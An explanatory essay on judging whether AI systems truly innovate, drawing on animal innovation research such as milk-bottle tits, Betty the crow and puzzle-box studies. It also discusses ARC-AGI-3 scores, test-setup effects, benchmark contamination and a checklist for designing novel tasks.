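# Measuring genuine novelty in AI problem solving with methods from animal innovation research

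## What counts as an innovation in animals and in AI

Behavioural innovation is the appearance of new, learned ways of doing things, and biologists have recorded it in animals from bees to apes. Much of the research tries to determine whether a solver (the animal, person or AI system under test) is working out something new or repeating a routine that it inherited or learned earlier, because the two look alike from outside. People who evaluate AI systems now have the same problem. A language model's answer to a hard question may be new, or it may closely follow something in its training text.

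The best-known case in animals is birds opening milk bottles. In 1921 people in Swaythling, near Southampton, saw birds they described as tits prise the waxed-board tops off bottles on doorsteps and drink the milk. The British Trust for Ornithology (BTO) later collected reports from across Britain and Ireland. Of the 400 records that named a species of tit, 246 were of blue tits and 142 of great tits, according to BTO's *Tits and Milk Bottles Enquiry 1939-1946*. By 1947 there were 89 records from places more than about 25 km from any earlier one. The organisers concluded that the habit had probably started independently many times, and that most birds then picked it up from others.

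The bottles and the food in them were new to tits, but the movement used to open them probably was not. McWaters, Kearsley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bumble bees that follow a stricter routine innovate less* that tits already use the same motor routines to get at food elsewhere. The researchers see more transfer than innovation both here and in Betty, a captive crow famous for bending a wire into a hook. Nobody knows whether the first bird worked anything out, either. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher, suggests in *Rethinking creative intelligence* that it may have been pecking at an insect on the lid. In an early notice of the survey in *Reviews*, J.M.C. (1950) reports two other guesses, that leaky tops taught birds to connect bottles with food or that birds were after the fat in the waxed covers.

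### Definitions

In a much-quoted 1985 definition, the primatologists Hans Kummer and Jane Goodall described an innovation as "a solution to a novel problem, or a novel solution to an old ...". The tits qualify under the first half because they applied an old solution to a new problem. Manrique et al. (2013) suggest that the two halves may be quite different cognitively, which is a reason to record the half each case falls under.

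In 2003, Simon Reader and Kevin Laland offered a tighter pair of definitions, which *Animal and human innovation* (Reader, Morand-Ferron and Flynn, 2016) restates. As a product, an innovation is "a new or modified learned behaviour not previously found in the population". As a process, it is whatever generates such behaviour and so adds new variants to the population's repertoire, which is everything its members can already do. The product definition lets an observer count innovations without knowing how they came about. Most people want to know about the process, but it is much harder to observe.

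The word "learned" excludes flukes. A bird that knocks a lid off once and never again has done something unusual, but a behaviour that the animal does not keep probably matters little to it. Ramsey, Bastian and van Schaik (2007), in *Animal innovation defined and operationalized*, add that the word also excludes behaviour that simply matures as the animal grows. They call a new act with no effect on later behaviour an improvisation, and they distinguish it from an innovation by what the animal does next. A chimpanzee that eats an unfamiliar fruit has innovated if it then seeks out or avoids that fruit. If its behaviour does not change, the first bite was an improvisation or an accident.

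The condition "not previously found in the population" keeps copied behaviours from being counted as innovations. Without it, species that copy a lot would look inventive. But the count then depends on how large the population is and how long people have watched it. Ramsey and colleagues consider this drawback too serious, so they define novelty relative to the individual. On their definition, an animal innovates when it acquires a new learned behaviour that neither social learning (picking it up from others) nor environmental induction fully explains. Environmental induction means that a change in the surroundings would produce the same behaviour in nearly any member of the species.

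Their example is an imaginary chimpanzee called Eureka, whose group has cracked a hard nut with branches for generations. Eureka starts using a stone and keeps doing so, and the others copy her. This counts as an innovation, but it would not if she had first watched a chimpanzee from a neighbouring group use a stone the same way. If a forest fire had instead driven the group to a place without branches, and most of them had taken up stones together, their surroundings would explain the change. A biologist who arrived some years later would see the same behaviour in all three cases.

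The evidence is mixed on whether bottles alone induced the tits' habit. J.M.C. noted that the habit might not appear in a district until several years after bottled milk did, and that nobody knew of it in Holland, where dairies used foil stoppers that English tits managed to open. Both gaps are hard to explain if bottles alone were enough to trigger the behaviour. But *Milk bottle-raiding birds pass on thieving ways to their flock*, in The Conversation, describes Canadian research from the 1980s which found that chickadees, the tits' North American relatives, quickly learned to pierce foil by themselves, and that watching another bird do it did not speed them up. This suggests that piercing foil is a fairly small step for this family of birds.

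Some researchers reserve "innovation" for the wide social spread of a new behaviour and call the new act itself "invention", as in *Not by transmission alone*. This usage is awkward for judging whether a solver did something new, because most new acts don't spread. Ramsey and colleagues cite a tally by Reader in which only 16% of 606 primate innovations had reached at least one other animal. Reader and Laland's product definition works better for judging novelty, provided the evaluator says "new to the individual" when the evidence shows only that.

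### What an evaluator has to settle first

Most disputes about whether something was new are about the standard of comparison. A tit that learns to open milk bottles by copying its neighbour does something new for itself. The first tit to open one in a district does something new for the local population, and the Swaythling bird, as far as anyone recorded, did something new for the world. An evaluator has to pick one of these levels before looking at the results, and has to say whether using a known solution on a new problem is enough or the solution must be new as well.

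Ramsey and Meneganzin (2025), in *Multilevel Innovativeness and Cross-Species Comparisons*, observe that any behaviour becomes more novel as its description gets finer. Eating grass is not new for a cow, but eating a particular species of wiregrass might be. Described in enough detail, every act is unique. Similarly, almost any long answer from a language model is a string of words that nobody has written before, so this alone is not evidence of innovation. Researchers have to fix the description in advance, at a level of detail where both "new" and "not new" are possible outcomes.

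Innovations differ in how far they depart from existing behaviour. Arbilly and Laland (2017), in *The magnitude of innovation and its evolution in social animals*, compare a bird that forages in a new patch, a bird that eats a new food, and a bird that carefully shapes a stick to pull a worm from a crevice. All three innovate on the broad definition, but it seems wrong to treat them as equals. Arbilly and Laland therefore propose measuring an innovation's magnitude, the distance between the new behaviour and the population's existing behaviour. In their simulation of 100 agents, the value of each innovation is drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on the population's mean, which they set at zero. A gene determines the standard deviation, so agents with a higher value of the gene tend to make larger departures. High-magnitude innovations appeared regularly even when innovation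 was rare, as long as its rate was fairly constant.

That result affects how to interpret a single impressive solution. About 2.3% of draws from a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. A solver with a thousand tries will therefore produce about twenty results that extreme, while an equally bold solver with ten tries will usually produce none. Reports of a striking solution should therefore include the number of attempts.

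The simulation simplifies by using payoff as its measure of distance, so a very different behaviour is automatically very good or very bad. Real solutions can be very different without being much better or worse, and Arbilly and Laland themselves expect that it will remain difficult to measure a real innovation in absolute terms. Brown (2022), in *Mapping Out the Landscape*, breaks innovation into several components. Ramsey and Meneganzin likewise separate how often a solver finds or makes opportunities, how often it uses them, how well the results work and how novel they are. Separating the components is probably right, though it gives an evaluator several measurements when many readers will want a single score.

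Innovations also differ in kind. Reader and colleagues report a division into four:

- novel invention, which comes from trial and error, insight or exploration;
- refinement, which improves an existing behaviour;
- recombination, which joins existing elements into something new, as when pigeons that had separately learned to push a box and to climb on one put the two together to reach a toy banana;
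- exaptation, which reuses a behaviour outside its original context.

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, devised the most widely used scheme for classifying human creativity. She defines a creative idea as one that is new, valuable and surprising, and says it arises in one of three ways. Combinational creativity means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as in a poetic image. Exploratory creativity means finding something nobody had found before within the rules of an established style or theory, such as a new chess opening. Transformational creativity means changing one of the rules, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. One of Boden's examples is Schoenberg, who abandoned the home key in music.

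The two schemes only partly overlap. Combinational creativity and recombination are nearly the same, and most refinement is exploration. Exaptation has no obvious equivalent in Boden's list. Transformation has none among the animal categories, perhaps because nobody can write down the rules that govern a tit's foraging, so nobody can tell when a bird has broken one. Mathematics and chess do have explicit rules, so Boden's scheme may be easier to apply to an AI system working in those fields than to any animal. The requirement of surprise is less helpful because surprise depends on the observer. After reviewing the rival theories of creativity, Shevlin suggests that comparative psychologists consider dropping the word "creativity" and working with more tractable notions such as innovation, improvisation and learning, which seems good advice for AI evaluators too.

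The bird behind one of the 89 distant records illustrates how these choices affect the verdict. If nobody missed an earlier case nearby and no travelling bird brought the habit in, its behaviour was new to itself and to its local population, but not to the world, because tits in Swaythling had done the same in 1921. The behaviour meets a definition of innovation that requires a new problem, but not one that requires a new movement. The innovation is modest in magnitude, roughly that of Arbilly and Laland's bird with the new food, and its kind is exaptation. These verdicts are compatible and rest on the same facts. Someone who reports only that the bird "innovated" leaves out what a second evaluator would need to agree or disagree.

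### Two ways of collecting evidence

Animal researchers get their evidence in two main ways. In a novel-task test, the experimenter presents an unfamiliar problem and records whether and how the animal solves it. McWaters and colleagues, for example, let laboratory-raised bumble bees feed from flat yellow artificial flowers, then gave them flowers with unfamiliar shapes, including one with a cap that the bee had to push aside or pry off. They timed each bee from landing to first drink. Bees that had followed the most repetitive routes among the familiar flowers were slower to solve the new ones. The method produces many instances in a short time and lets the experimenter change one factor while holding others steady. But the experimenter has also chosen the problem and the answer beforehand, and a hungry captive animal with nothing else to do may behave differently from a wild one with alternatives.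 The task is also new only to the individual bee, since its ancestors spent a very long time getting into complicated flowers.

A field innovation count is a tally of new behaviours that people report outside experiments, corrected for how hard they were looking. Researchers have compiled more than 2,500 such reports for birds and more than 500 for primates. In western Sydney, for example, sulphur-crested cockatoos have recently learned to work the twist handles of public drinking fountains. *Emergence of a novel drinking innovation in an urban population* reports 525 attempts at one fountain in 44 days. The claim that the behaviour is new depends on nobody having seen it elsewhere, although such fountains are common. Counts like this cover problems that animals actually face, but they favour behaviours that people notice easily and reveal little about the mental process. Ramsey and Meneganzin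 caution that counts also depend on opportunity, just as a mediocre angler who fishes every weekend may catch more in a year than an expert who fishes for a few weeks each summer.

### Language models and the return of the question

In AI evaluation, lists of reported AI discoveries roughly correspond to field innovation counts, and benchmarks to novel-task tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and evaluators use it to compare models by the share of problems each gets right. Whether a benchmark tests for anything new depends on what the model was trained on.

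A language model is a program that predicts text as a series of tokens, which are chunks of characters such as whole words or common numbers. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, engineers run the model over an enormous collection of books, websites, scientific papers and computer code. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. After trillions of such steps, the model can produce fluent text, state facts, apply methods, and reproduce some passages word for word.

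Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model trained to predict people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as running code to see if it works. This stage is closer to how a tit might work out how to open a lid, since trial and error can lead a model to methods that were not in its training text. It is also a second source of prior exposure (any earlier contact with the task, its solution or close relatives of either), because the practice tasks may resemble the test. Developers normally freeze the weights when training ends, so anything the model works out in one session is unavailable in later ones unless the surrounding software saves it.

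The animal researcher's question also applies to AI. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 lecture at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, lists reasons why benchmark scores can overstate what a model can do. One is contamination, in which the test problems or their solutions were in the training data, so the model may succeed by reproducing a memorised solution. Another is what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, in which the exact question was not in the training data but the model can interpolate an answer from similar ones. Both threaten a benchmark's construct validity, which is how well it measures the general ability it is meant to measure.

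Approximate retrieval is harder to deal with than contamination. Contamination cannot explain the solution of a problem that nobody had solved before, but a similar argument may already have been published. In that case, judging how new the solution is, and in what way, is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict on novelty. It is also unclear where approximate retrieval ends and ordinary skill begins. A tit that treats a bottle top like a piece of bark is adapting an old solution to a similar problem, and many biologists still call that an innovation.

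Reader and Laland's definition needs some adjustment before it fits a language model. It requires the behaviour to be learned, but a model with frozen weights retains nothing, so even a brilliant answer would be an improvisation by the standard of the chimpanzee and the fruit. A workable substitute is to check whether the model reaches the solution again on repeated runs, or stores it somewhere and uses it later. "Population" is harder to adapt, because it could mean copies of the same model, all AI systems, or people too. There is a good case for including people, because a model can pick up what they have written by something very like social learning. Leaving them out would be like crediting Eureka with the stone after she had watched the neighbours. The counterpart of her forest fire is a prompt so full of hints that nearly any model would give the same answer.

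### Whether methods for animals suit language models

Several researchers have argued that AI evaluators should borrow from comparative cognition, the study of how different species acquire and use information. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) proposes five principles from animal research and applies them to transitive inference, which means inferring "A is above C" from "A is above B" and "B is above C". Mitchell's lecture recommends that evaluators distrust their tendency to see human traits in machines, run controls for other strategies that could produce the same success, vary the test items, and examine how a model gets its answers. Mitchell thinks AI evaluators have largely ignored the advice about controls.

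Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) make the most balanced version of the case in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, because they warn against giving too little credit as well as too much. The standard example of too much credit is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around him. Their example of too little credit comes from research on dogs. In early studies, researchers hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. The dogs searched badly, and researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work indicated that the moving container had distracted them, and other measures suggest that they do have the ability. Language models have had a similar problem with long sums. A model receives numbers as tokens of uneven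 length, so a failure at addition may reflect how the digits are grouped, and performance improves greatly when testers reduce that obstacle.

An obvious objection to using these methods is that language models are too unlike animals. They have no body, hunger or evolutionary past, and they have learned from more text than any person could read. Mitchell's own list of problems with benchmarks gives this objection some support. If exams designed for people mislead when given to models, because they rest on assumptions that hold only for people, then tasks designed for crows might mislead too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* also urges care in applying psychologically loaded terms such as "episodic memory" to machines, and accepts that AI may sometimes need its own new concepts.

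Voudouris and colleagues reply that comparative cognition developed around this difficulty. Its researchers have had to compare humans with bees and octopuses, and some now study slime moulds, which have no neurons. Cuttlefish and vertebrates diverged over 550 million years ago, yet biologists test cuttlefish for a form of memory that they also study in jays. On this view, the field's habit of asking what else could have produced a result is much more useful to AI research than any particular puzzle box.

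The reply is a convincing defence of control experiments, since a control does not assume that the solver resembles anything else. Models are even easier to test than tits in one respect, because an evaluator can run the same model a thousand times from the same starting point, with no memory of earlier runs. The reply is weaker where a method depends on knowing what the solver has met before. A keeper's notes can cover most of what a hand-raised bird has met, but even the developer may not know what a model has met in trillions of tokens of training data.

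## Building a task the solver has not met before

When nobody can list everything a solver has met, an evaluator can use a novel-task test, which presents a problem that did not exist before. For animals, this is usually a puzzle box with a reward inside, an obstacle in the way and at least one action that gets past it. The reward should be something the animal already knows and wants, because the evaluator learns nothing about its ability if it ignores the box. The obstacle should be unfamiliar but physically possible for the animal to overcome. Difficulty also has to vary, because a task that all or none of the animals solve does not distinguish between them.

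Meeting all these conditions at once is hard. Reader and colleagues warn that a task can easily measure skill at one puzzle instead of a general tendency, or favour animals whose senses, bodies or appetites suit it. They recommend giving each animal several tasks of different difficulty.

### A box with four solutions

Auersperg, von Bayern and colleagues (2011), in *Flexibility in Problem Solving and Tool Use*, built a multi-access box for two species with a reputation for cleverness, the kea (a mountain parrot from New Zealand) and the New Caledonian crow. The box was a transparent 23 cm cube with food on a pole in the middle and a different way to get it out through each wall. A bird could pull a string tied to the food, open a hinged window by its hook-shaped handle, drop a marble down a chute to knock the food off the pole, or push the food off with a stick. Once a bird had mastered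 one solution, for example by using it correctly in nine trials out of ten, the researchers blocked that opening, because a bird with a working method would have had little reason to look for another.

Six kea and four crows took the test; a fifth crow never got used to the box. In the first session the kea found 2.33 solutions on average and the crows 0.75. Every bird mastered the string first. After the researchers blocked it, the kea needed an average of 1.3 sessions to master a second solution. Three of the crows needed 2, 4 and 11 sessions, and the fourth never mastered a second solution. Only one bird of each species mastered all four solutions, a kea called Kermit and a crow called Uék.

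These results don't establish that kea are more innovative than the crows, because the crows were much warier of the box and touched it less. Beak shape also mattered, since kea have strongly curved beaks and cannot hold a stick straight out in front of them. One kea, Kermit, got round this by pressing one end of the stick against the opening, holding it there with a foot, moving his beak to the other end and steering from behind. The other five kea carried sticks to the correct opening but failed to get them in. They may have had the right idea, but a pass-or-fail score would not record it.

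The birds' histories also limit what counts as new. Both species had pulled strings and put objects into tubes in earlier experiments, so their string and marble solutions probably adapted familiar actions to an unfamiliar box. Kermit's stick technique is a better candidate for a new solution. Kea are not known to use tools in the wild and do not build nests from twigs. Auersperg and colleagues describe Kermit's technique as the first experimental evidence of a parrot using a stick as a tool. But Kermit first succeeded in the eighth session, when the box was no longer new.

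### Twenty tasks at once

The multi-access box holds one reward at a time, so it is a poor way to measure how fast an animal innovates. *Using an Innovation Arena to compare wild-caught and laboratory Goffin's cockatoos* (Rössler, Mioduszewska et al., 2020) therefore uses 20 small puzzle boxes set out in a semicircle, each with its own mechanism and piece of food. A bird had 20 minutes to open as many as it could. The researchers then refilled and shuffled the boxes and tested the bird again on another day, until it had gone five sessions without solving an additional task or ten without solving any. They designed every task to be solvable with a beak, a foot or a hand so that other species could later be compared.

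The tasks varied widely in difficulty. Based on the study's statistical estimates, a wild-caught bird of average engagement had roughly a 97% chance of solving the easiest task, a seesaw, in a given session, and under a 1% chance of solving the hardest, which required getting through a sheet of toilet paper.

Rössler and colleagues compared 11 laboratory-raised cockatoos with 8 that they had caught in Indonesia and kept temporarily. Ten of the laboratory birds worked at the boxes without encouragement, but only three of the wild-caught birds did. After controlling for engagement, the researchers detected no difference between the groups in the chance of success. They conclude that captivity affects these birds' motivation to solve puzzles but not their ability.

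That may well be right, but three motivated wild birds is a small sample. The adjustment for engagement is also questionable. It is based partly on the number of tasks a bird touched without solving, which depends in part on how good the bird is at solving them. Adjusting for it could remove some of the difference the study was looking for.

The total number of successes also overstates how often the birds innovated. They solved tasks 2,509 times, but 19 birds with 20 tasks each can produce at most 380 first solutions. At least 2,129 of the successes (about 85%) were therefore repeats of something the bird had already worked out. The number of different tasks each bird solved is a better measure, and by it the motivated birds in both groups did about equally well.

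Using many tasks kept one poorly chosen task from distorting the comparison. The laboratory birds did noticeably better at a task that required pushing a bolt, which was the fourth easiest for them but the eleventh easiest for the wild-caught birds. All the laboratory birds had used sticks to push food in earlier experiments. With only this task, researchers could have mistaken that practice for greater innovativeness. The birds also solved some boxes in several ways. In one task, the intended solution was to unbend a wire that held a window shut, but some laboratory birds took the hinges off instead.

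### A hook that children have to invent

Researchers first gave the hook task to New Caledonian crows, including Betty, and later adapted it for children. The child gets a straight pipe cleaner and must bend it into a hook to lift a small bucket from the bottom of a tall, narrow tube. According to Reader and colleagues, even children approaching eight have difficulty inventing the hook, although much younger children readily make one after watching someone else do it.

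The demonstration makes the failures informative. A child who succeeds after watching clearly has the dexterity to make a hook, so they must have lacked the idea before. Sarah Beck and colleagues, who introduced the children's version in 2011, also found that four- to seven-year-olds would choose a ready-made hook, so recognising a useful tool is much easier than inventing one.

The task is clear but limited, because it has one problem and essentially one answer, and it works only once per child. After a single demonstration, it becomes a test of imitation. It can still be new to the next child, though, and the same is true of puzzle boxes, even though researchers have published their designs in detail. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that in a later study with the multi-access box, 11 of 14 captive blue-fronted amazon parrots found the string solution. They could not have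 learned it from the 2011 paper. (The free-ranging parrots in that study often arrived in pairs, so some may have learned by watching.) Publishing an AI benchmark's tasks, however, can expose every later model to them.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is probably the closest AI equivalent of a puzzle box. It consists of simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The model can press a few keys or select a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to find out by acting what the objects are, what the keys do and how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules that the player should have discovered earlier. This helps test the requirement that an innovation be learned, because a lucky move on one level is of little use on the next unless the solver remembers why it worked.

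A model with frozen weights can keep such lessons in its notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that writes confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files and consults them later. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, with no training on the test games.

The foundation's launch report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the designers tried to make the games new. They left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols, and avoided similarities to existing video games. They also compared the games with one another, and judged two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Except in some opening levels, a player pressing keys at random was not supposed to beat a level more than once in 10,000 tries. The foundation published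 25 games as examples and held back 110, of which 55 are for testing commercial models over the internet and 55 are for a competition in which entries run offline.

The score for each level is a human baseline divided by the model's number of moves, with the result squared. The baseline is roughly the median number of moves among testers who finished. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, at which point the test stops. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a model that matched people on the first level and then got stuck would score 6.7%. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% overall, so it was struggling even with the tutorial levels.

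The launch report says that people can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The gap between people and AI at launch was real, but the foundation had selected games that would show it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the design goal as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

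Some of people's advantage over the models may have had little to do with innovation, because models receive each grid as text while people see shapes. *DiG-bench* (2026) recast the logic of five public games as short strings of characters, and people's advantage in number of moves did not reappear. The foundation argues that perception was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers gave it better supporting software without changing the input format. Both explanations could be partly right, since a readable format can still make a problem harder, just as thick, painted sticks may have made the crows' task harder. The *DiG-bench* result can't settle the question, because it comes from only five games, which approximate the originals.

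To keep the games novel, the designers left out language and specialist knowledge, so the results provide little evidence of whether a model could innovate in chemistry or law. Testing a commercial model also means sending the hidden games to its developer's servers, which could expose them. The offline competition avoids that risk, but it excludes the strongest models, whose developers do not release the weights.

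### When the test setup changes the score

To play these games, a language model needs a test setup, meaning the software, tools, instructions and budget that surround it. Developers often call the software part a harness. Choices about the setup turned out to matter a great deal, and *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that ARC-AGI-3 leaves many of them open, including how the model's memory works.

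In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model had done so badly. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning (the working it writes before answering) after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

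The gap between setups was still large for the next generation of models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score on the hidden games was 62.7% with the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning, the model scored 99.9%, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapter. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka", put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% on the standard setup. Faisal (December 2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, put it at 81.2%.

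| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

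The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the software too much credit for the 99.9% score. On the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and most of that difference must come from the models. Retained reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3%, and that was on games the designers had made easier.

The gap between setups does not by itself undermine the claim that the model solved something new, because the hidden games were equally unfamiliar in both runs and general-purpose memory contains no hints about any of them. One score measures how well the model handles a new game when it can remember its reasoning, and the other measures how well it does when it has to rely on its notes. The first is closer to how people use these models, but any claim about the 99.9% should specify that the model achieved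 it with memory. It would also be unfair to rank GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% above Fable 5.2's 81.2%, because the order is reversed on the standard setup.

A high score is weaker evidence of innovation when the setup contains knowledge of the tasks. Opus 4.6 achieved its 97.1% with software that a team at Duke University had built while working with three of the public games. With the same software, it scored 0% on another game. The foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, which involves no innovation. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes an intermediate case, in which software has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. The method seems general, but the result covers only public games, and the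 team reran the games with weaker scores using another model or setting and kept the higher score.

François Chollet, who created the ARC series, sets sensible conditions for the settings a developer may use. The Decoder reports that he accepts general settings if the developer did not create them for ARC-AGI-3, all its customers can use them, and testers report the settings and the cost.

### How novelty wears off

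The earlier ARC benchmarks show that keeping a test private does not guarantee that its tasks are new to the solver. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 used static puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. The foundation kept the official test puzzles private, but they resembled the public ones. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve more puzzles of the same type, check the answers automatically, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of such puzzles, the model has probably practised something similar to any given private puzzle.

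The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, referred in its reasoning to the colours ARC assigns to those numbers, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model had learned the format, though not that it had been trained on the test puzzles. The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Better reasoning, better software and greater familiarity with ARC probably all contributed, but nobody can say how much each did.

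ARC Prize says the games in ARC-AGI-3 "can't be memorized" because the test set is hidden. This holds for the individual games as long as they stay hidden, but it does not rule out practice on similar ones. The designers reduced this risk by giving the hidden games mostly different rules from the public ones. Still, the November result (100%) was a less clean test of novelty than the March result (0.5%), because developers had had eight months to study the format. The November result is more carefully described as GPT-6.2 Astra solving unfamiliar games of a familiar type. ARC Prize is already working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027.

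The Animal-AI Environment tests agents on unfamiliar problems built from familiar parts. Researchers released it in 2019 for a competition in which AI agents looked for food in a simulated arena containing walls, ramps and other objects. Entrants could train their agents on any arrangement of these objects, but the organisers kept the test arrangements, many of them based on animal experiments, secret. An agent that passed had therefore done something new with familiar objects. The competition did not test how agents respond to wholly unfamiliar objects. The organisers published the test arrangements afterwards, so later developers could train on those too.

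First Proof relies on timing instead. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released ten questions from their own research. They had proved the answers but not published them, and they kept the proofs encrypted for about a week while people tried the questions on AI systems. Unlike in benchmarks of open mathematical problems, every question is known to have a solution, and the judges have a proof to compare answers with. But specialists have to do a lot of work to find the problems and read the attempted proofs. Ten questions are also too few for fine comparisons, and each set stops being new as soon as the answers are published. Keeping the proofs secret rules out contamination, but a system could still answer by approximate retrieval.

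### A checklist for the task designer

1. Settle in advance what should be new, and to whom.
2. List the solver's earlier contact with each part of the task. For an AI model, compare the release dates of the task and its format with the end of the model's training.
3. Check that the solver will engage. Auersperg and colleagues first let the birds take food from the box with one wall missing. The AI equivalent is a trivial task in the same format, which shows whether the model can read the input and make a move.
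4. Use tasks that range from very easy to nearly impossible, and discard those that random attempts can solve.
5. Allow several solutions and record how the solver succeeded. Once it has mastered one, block that route and see whether it finds another.
6. Show the solution to some of the solvers that failed, or to fresh copies of a model. If they then succeed, lack of skill was not the problem.
7. Count first solutions separately from repeats.
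8. Fix the test setup before seeing any scores, and publish its memory rules, tools, budget and cost. If possible, run a second setup, and try both on tasks that their builders have never seen.
9. Give the hidden tasks different rules from the published examples, and keep a reserve that no outside server has received.
10. Date every score, and replace the tasks once their solutions, or large numbers of close imitations, are in circulation.

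## Checking whether the solution already existed

A task can be new to a solver even if its solution already exists. After a success, the evaluator therefore has to look for precedents, meaning earlier cases of the same solution. These can take years to find. Biologists needed more than a decade to find a precedent for the wire bending of Betty the crow.

### Betty's hook

Betty was a New Caledonian crow, caught in the wild as a juvenile and kept in Oxford from March 2000. In *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*, Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik (2002) describe an experiment in which she and a male crow could choose between a hooked wire and a straight one to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical pipe. On the fifth trial the male took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight wire into a hook and lifted the bucket with it.

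The researchers then supplied only straight wire. They counted ten valid trials, leaving out seven in which a bird dropped the wire irretrievably into the pipe. Betty bent the wire and got the food in nine of them, and the male got it once with a straight wire. She wedged one end in sticky tape, or held it in her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak.

It was reasonable to read this as invention. Betty had used ready-made wire hooks but had never seen anyone make one, and her only known contact with bendable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. Wild crows of her species do make hooked tools, but nobody had reported them bending anything, and Weir and colleagues doubted that her method would work on natural materials. She also usually probed with the straight wire for about 15 seconds before bending it, which suggests she bent it because the straight wire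 had failed.

The 2002 paper left open how much Betty understood. But Christian Rutz, a biologist at the University of St Andrews, told Science News that people came to regard the result as "one of the most compelling demonstrations of insightful behavior" in animals (*Betty the crow may not have invented her hook-bending tool trick*).

### What wild crows turned out to do

Rutz's own group found the precedent. Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, report on 18 wild-caught crows that made 85 hooked tools from plant stems in field aviaries, to get food out of holes in logs. Ten of the birds bent the shafts of some or all of their tools, using three techniques:

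- All ten trapped the stick underfoot and pulled or twisted it with the bill (45 times).
- One bird pushed the tool against a hard surface (8 times).
- Another bird wedged the tool upright in a hole and pulled the shaft sideways (3 times), as Betty had done.

The researchers later saw wild crows bending their stem tools too. A stem springs back unless the crow bends it well past the shape it wants, so crows bend stems vigorously. The same force produces a sharp bend in soft garden wire. Betty may have been doing what crows normally do with stems, but with a material that exaggerated the effect.

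The precedent is not exact. Wild crows carve the hook from the joint where a side branch met the main stem and bend the shaft only to make it more curved, whereas Betty made the hook itself by bending. So the movement was probably in her species' repertoire, but the material was new and her use of the movement may have been too. That would make her hook an exaptation, like the tits' opening of milk bottles. Nobody knows whether she had bent a twig before her capture. Researchers can avoid that uncertainty by testing hand-raised crows, whose keepers know their whole history.

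The habit of bending tools was easy to miss because researchers had seen so few crows make hooks. In 2002, they knew of hook-making in the wild only from brief glimpses of four cases. Two years later, researchers described ten more cases at close range and again reported no bending, but only two crows had made all ten tools. Eight of the 18 birds in the aviaries never bent a tool. If the two earlier crows had come at random from that group, the chance that neither was a bender would have been 8/18 × 7/17, or about 18%. The chance of seeing no bending would have been higher, because some benders did it only some of the time.

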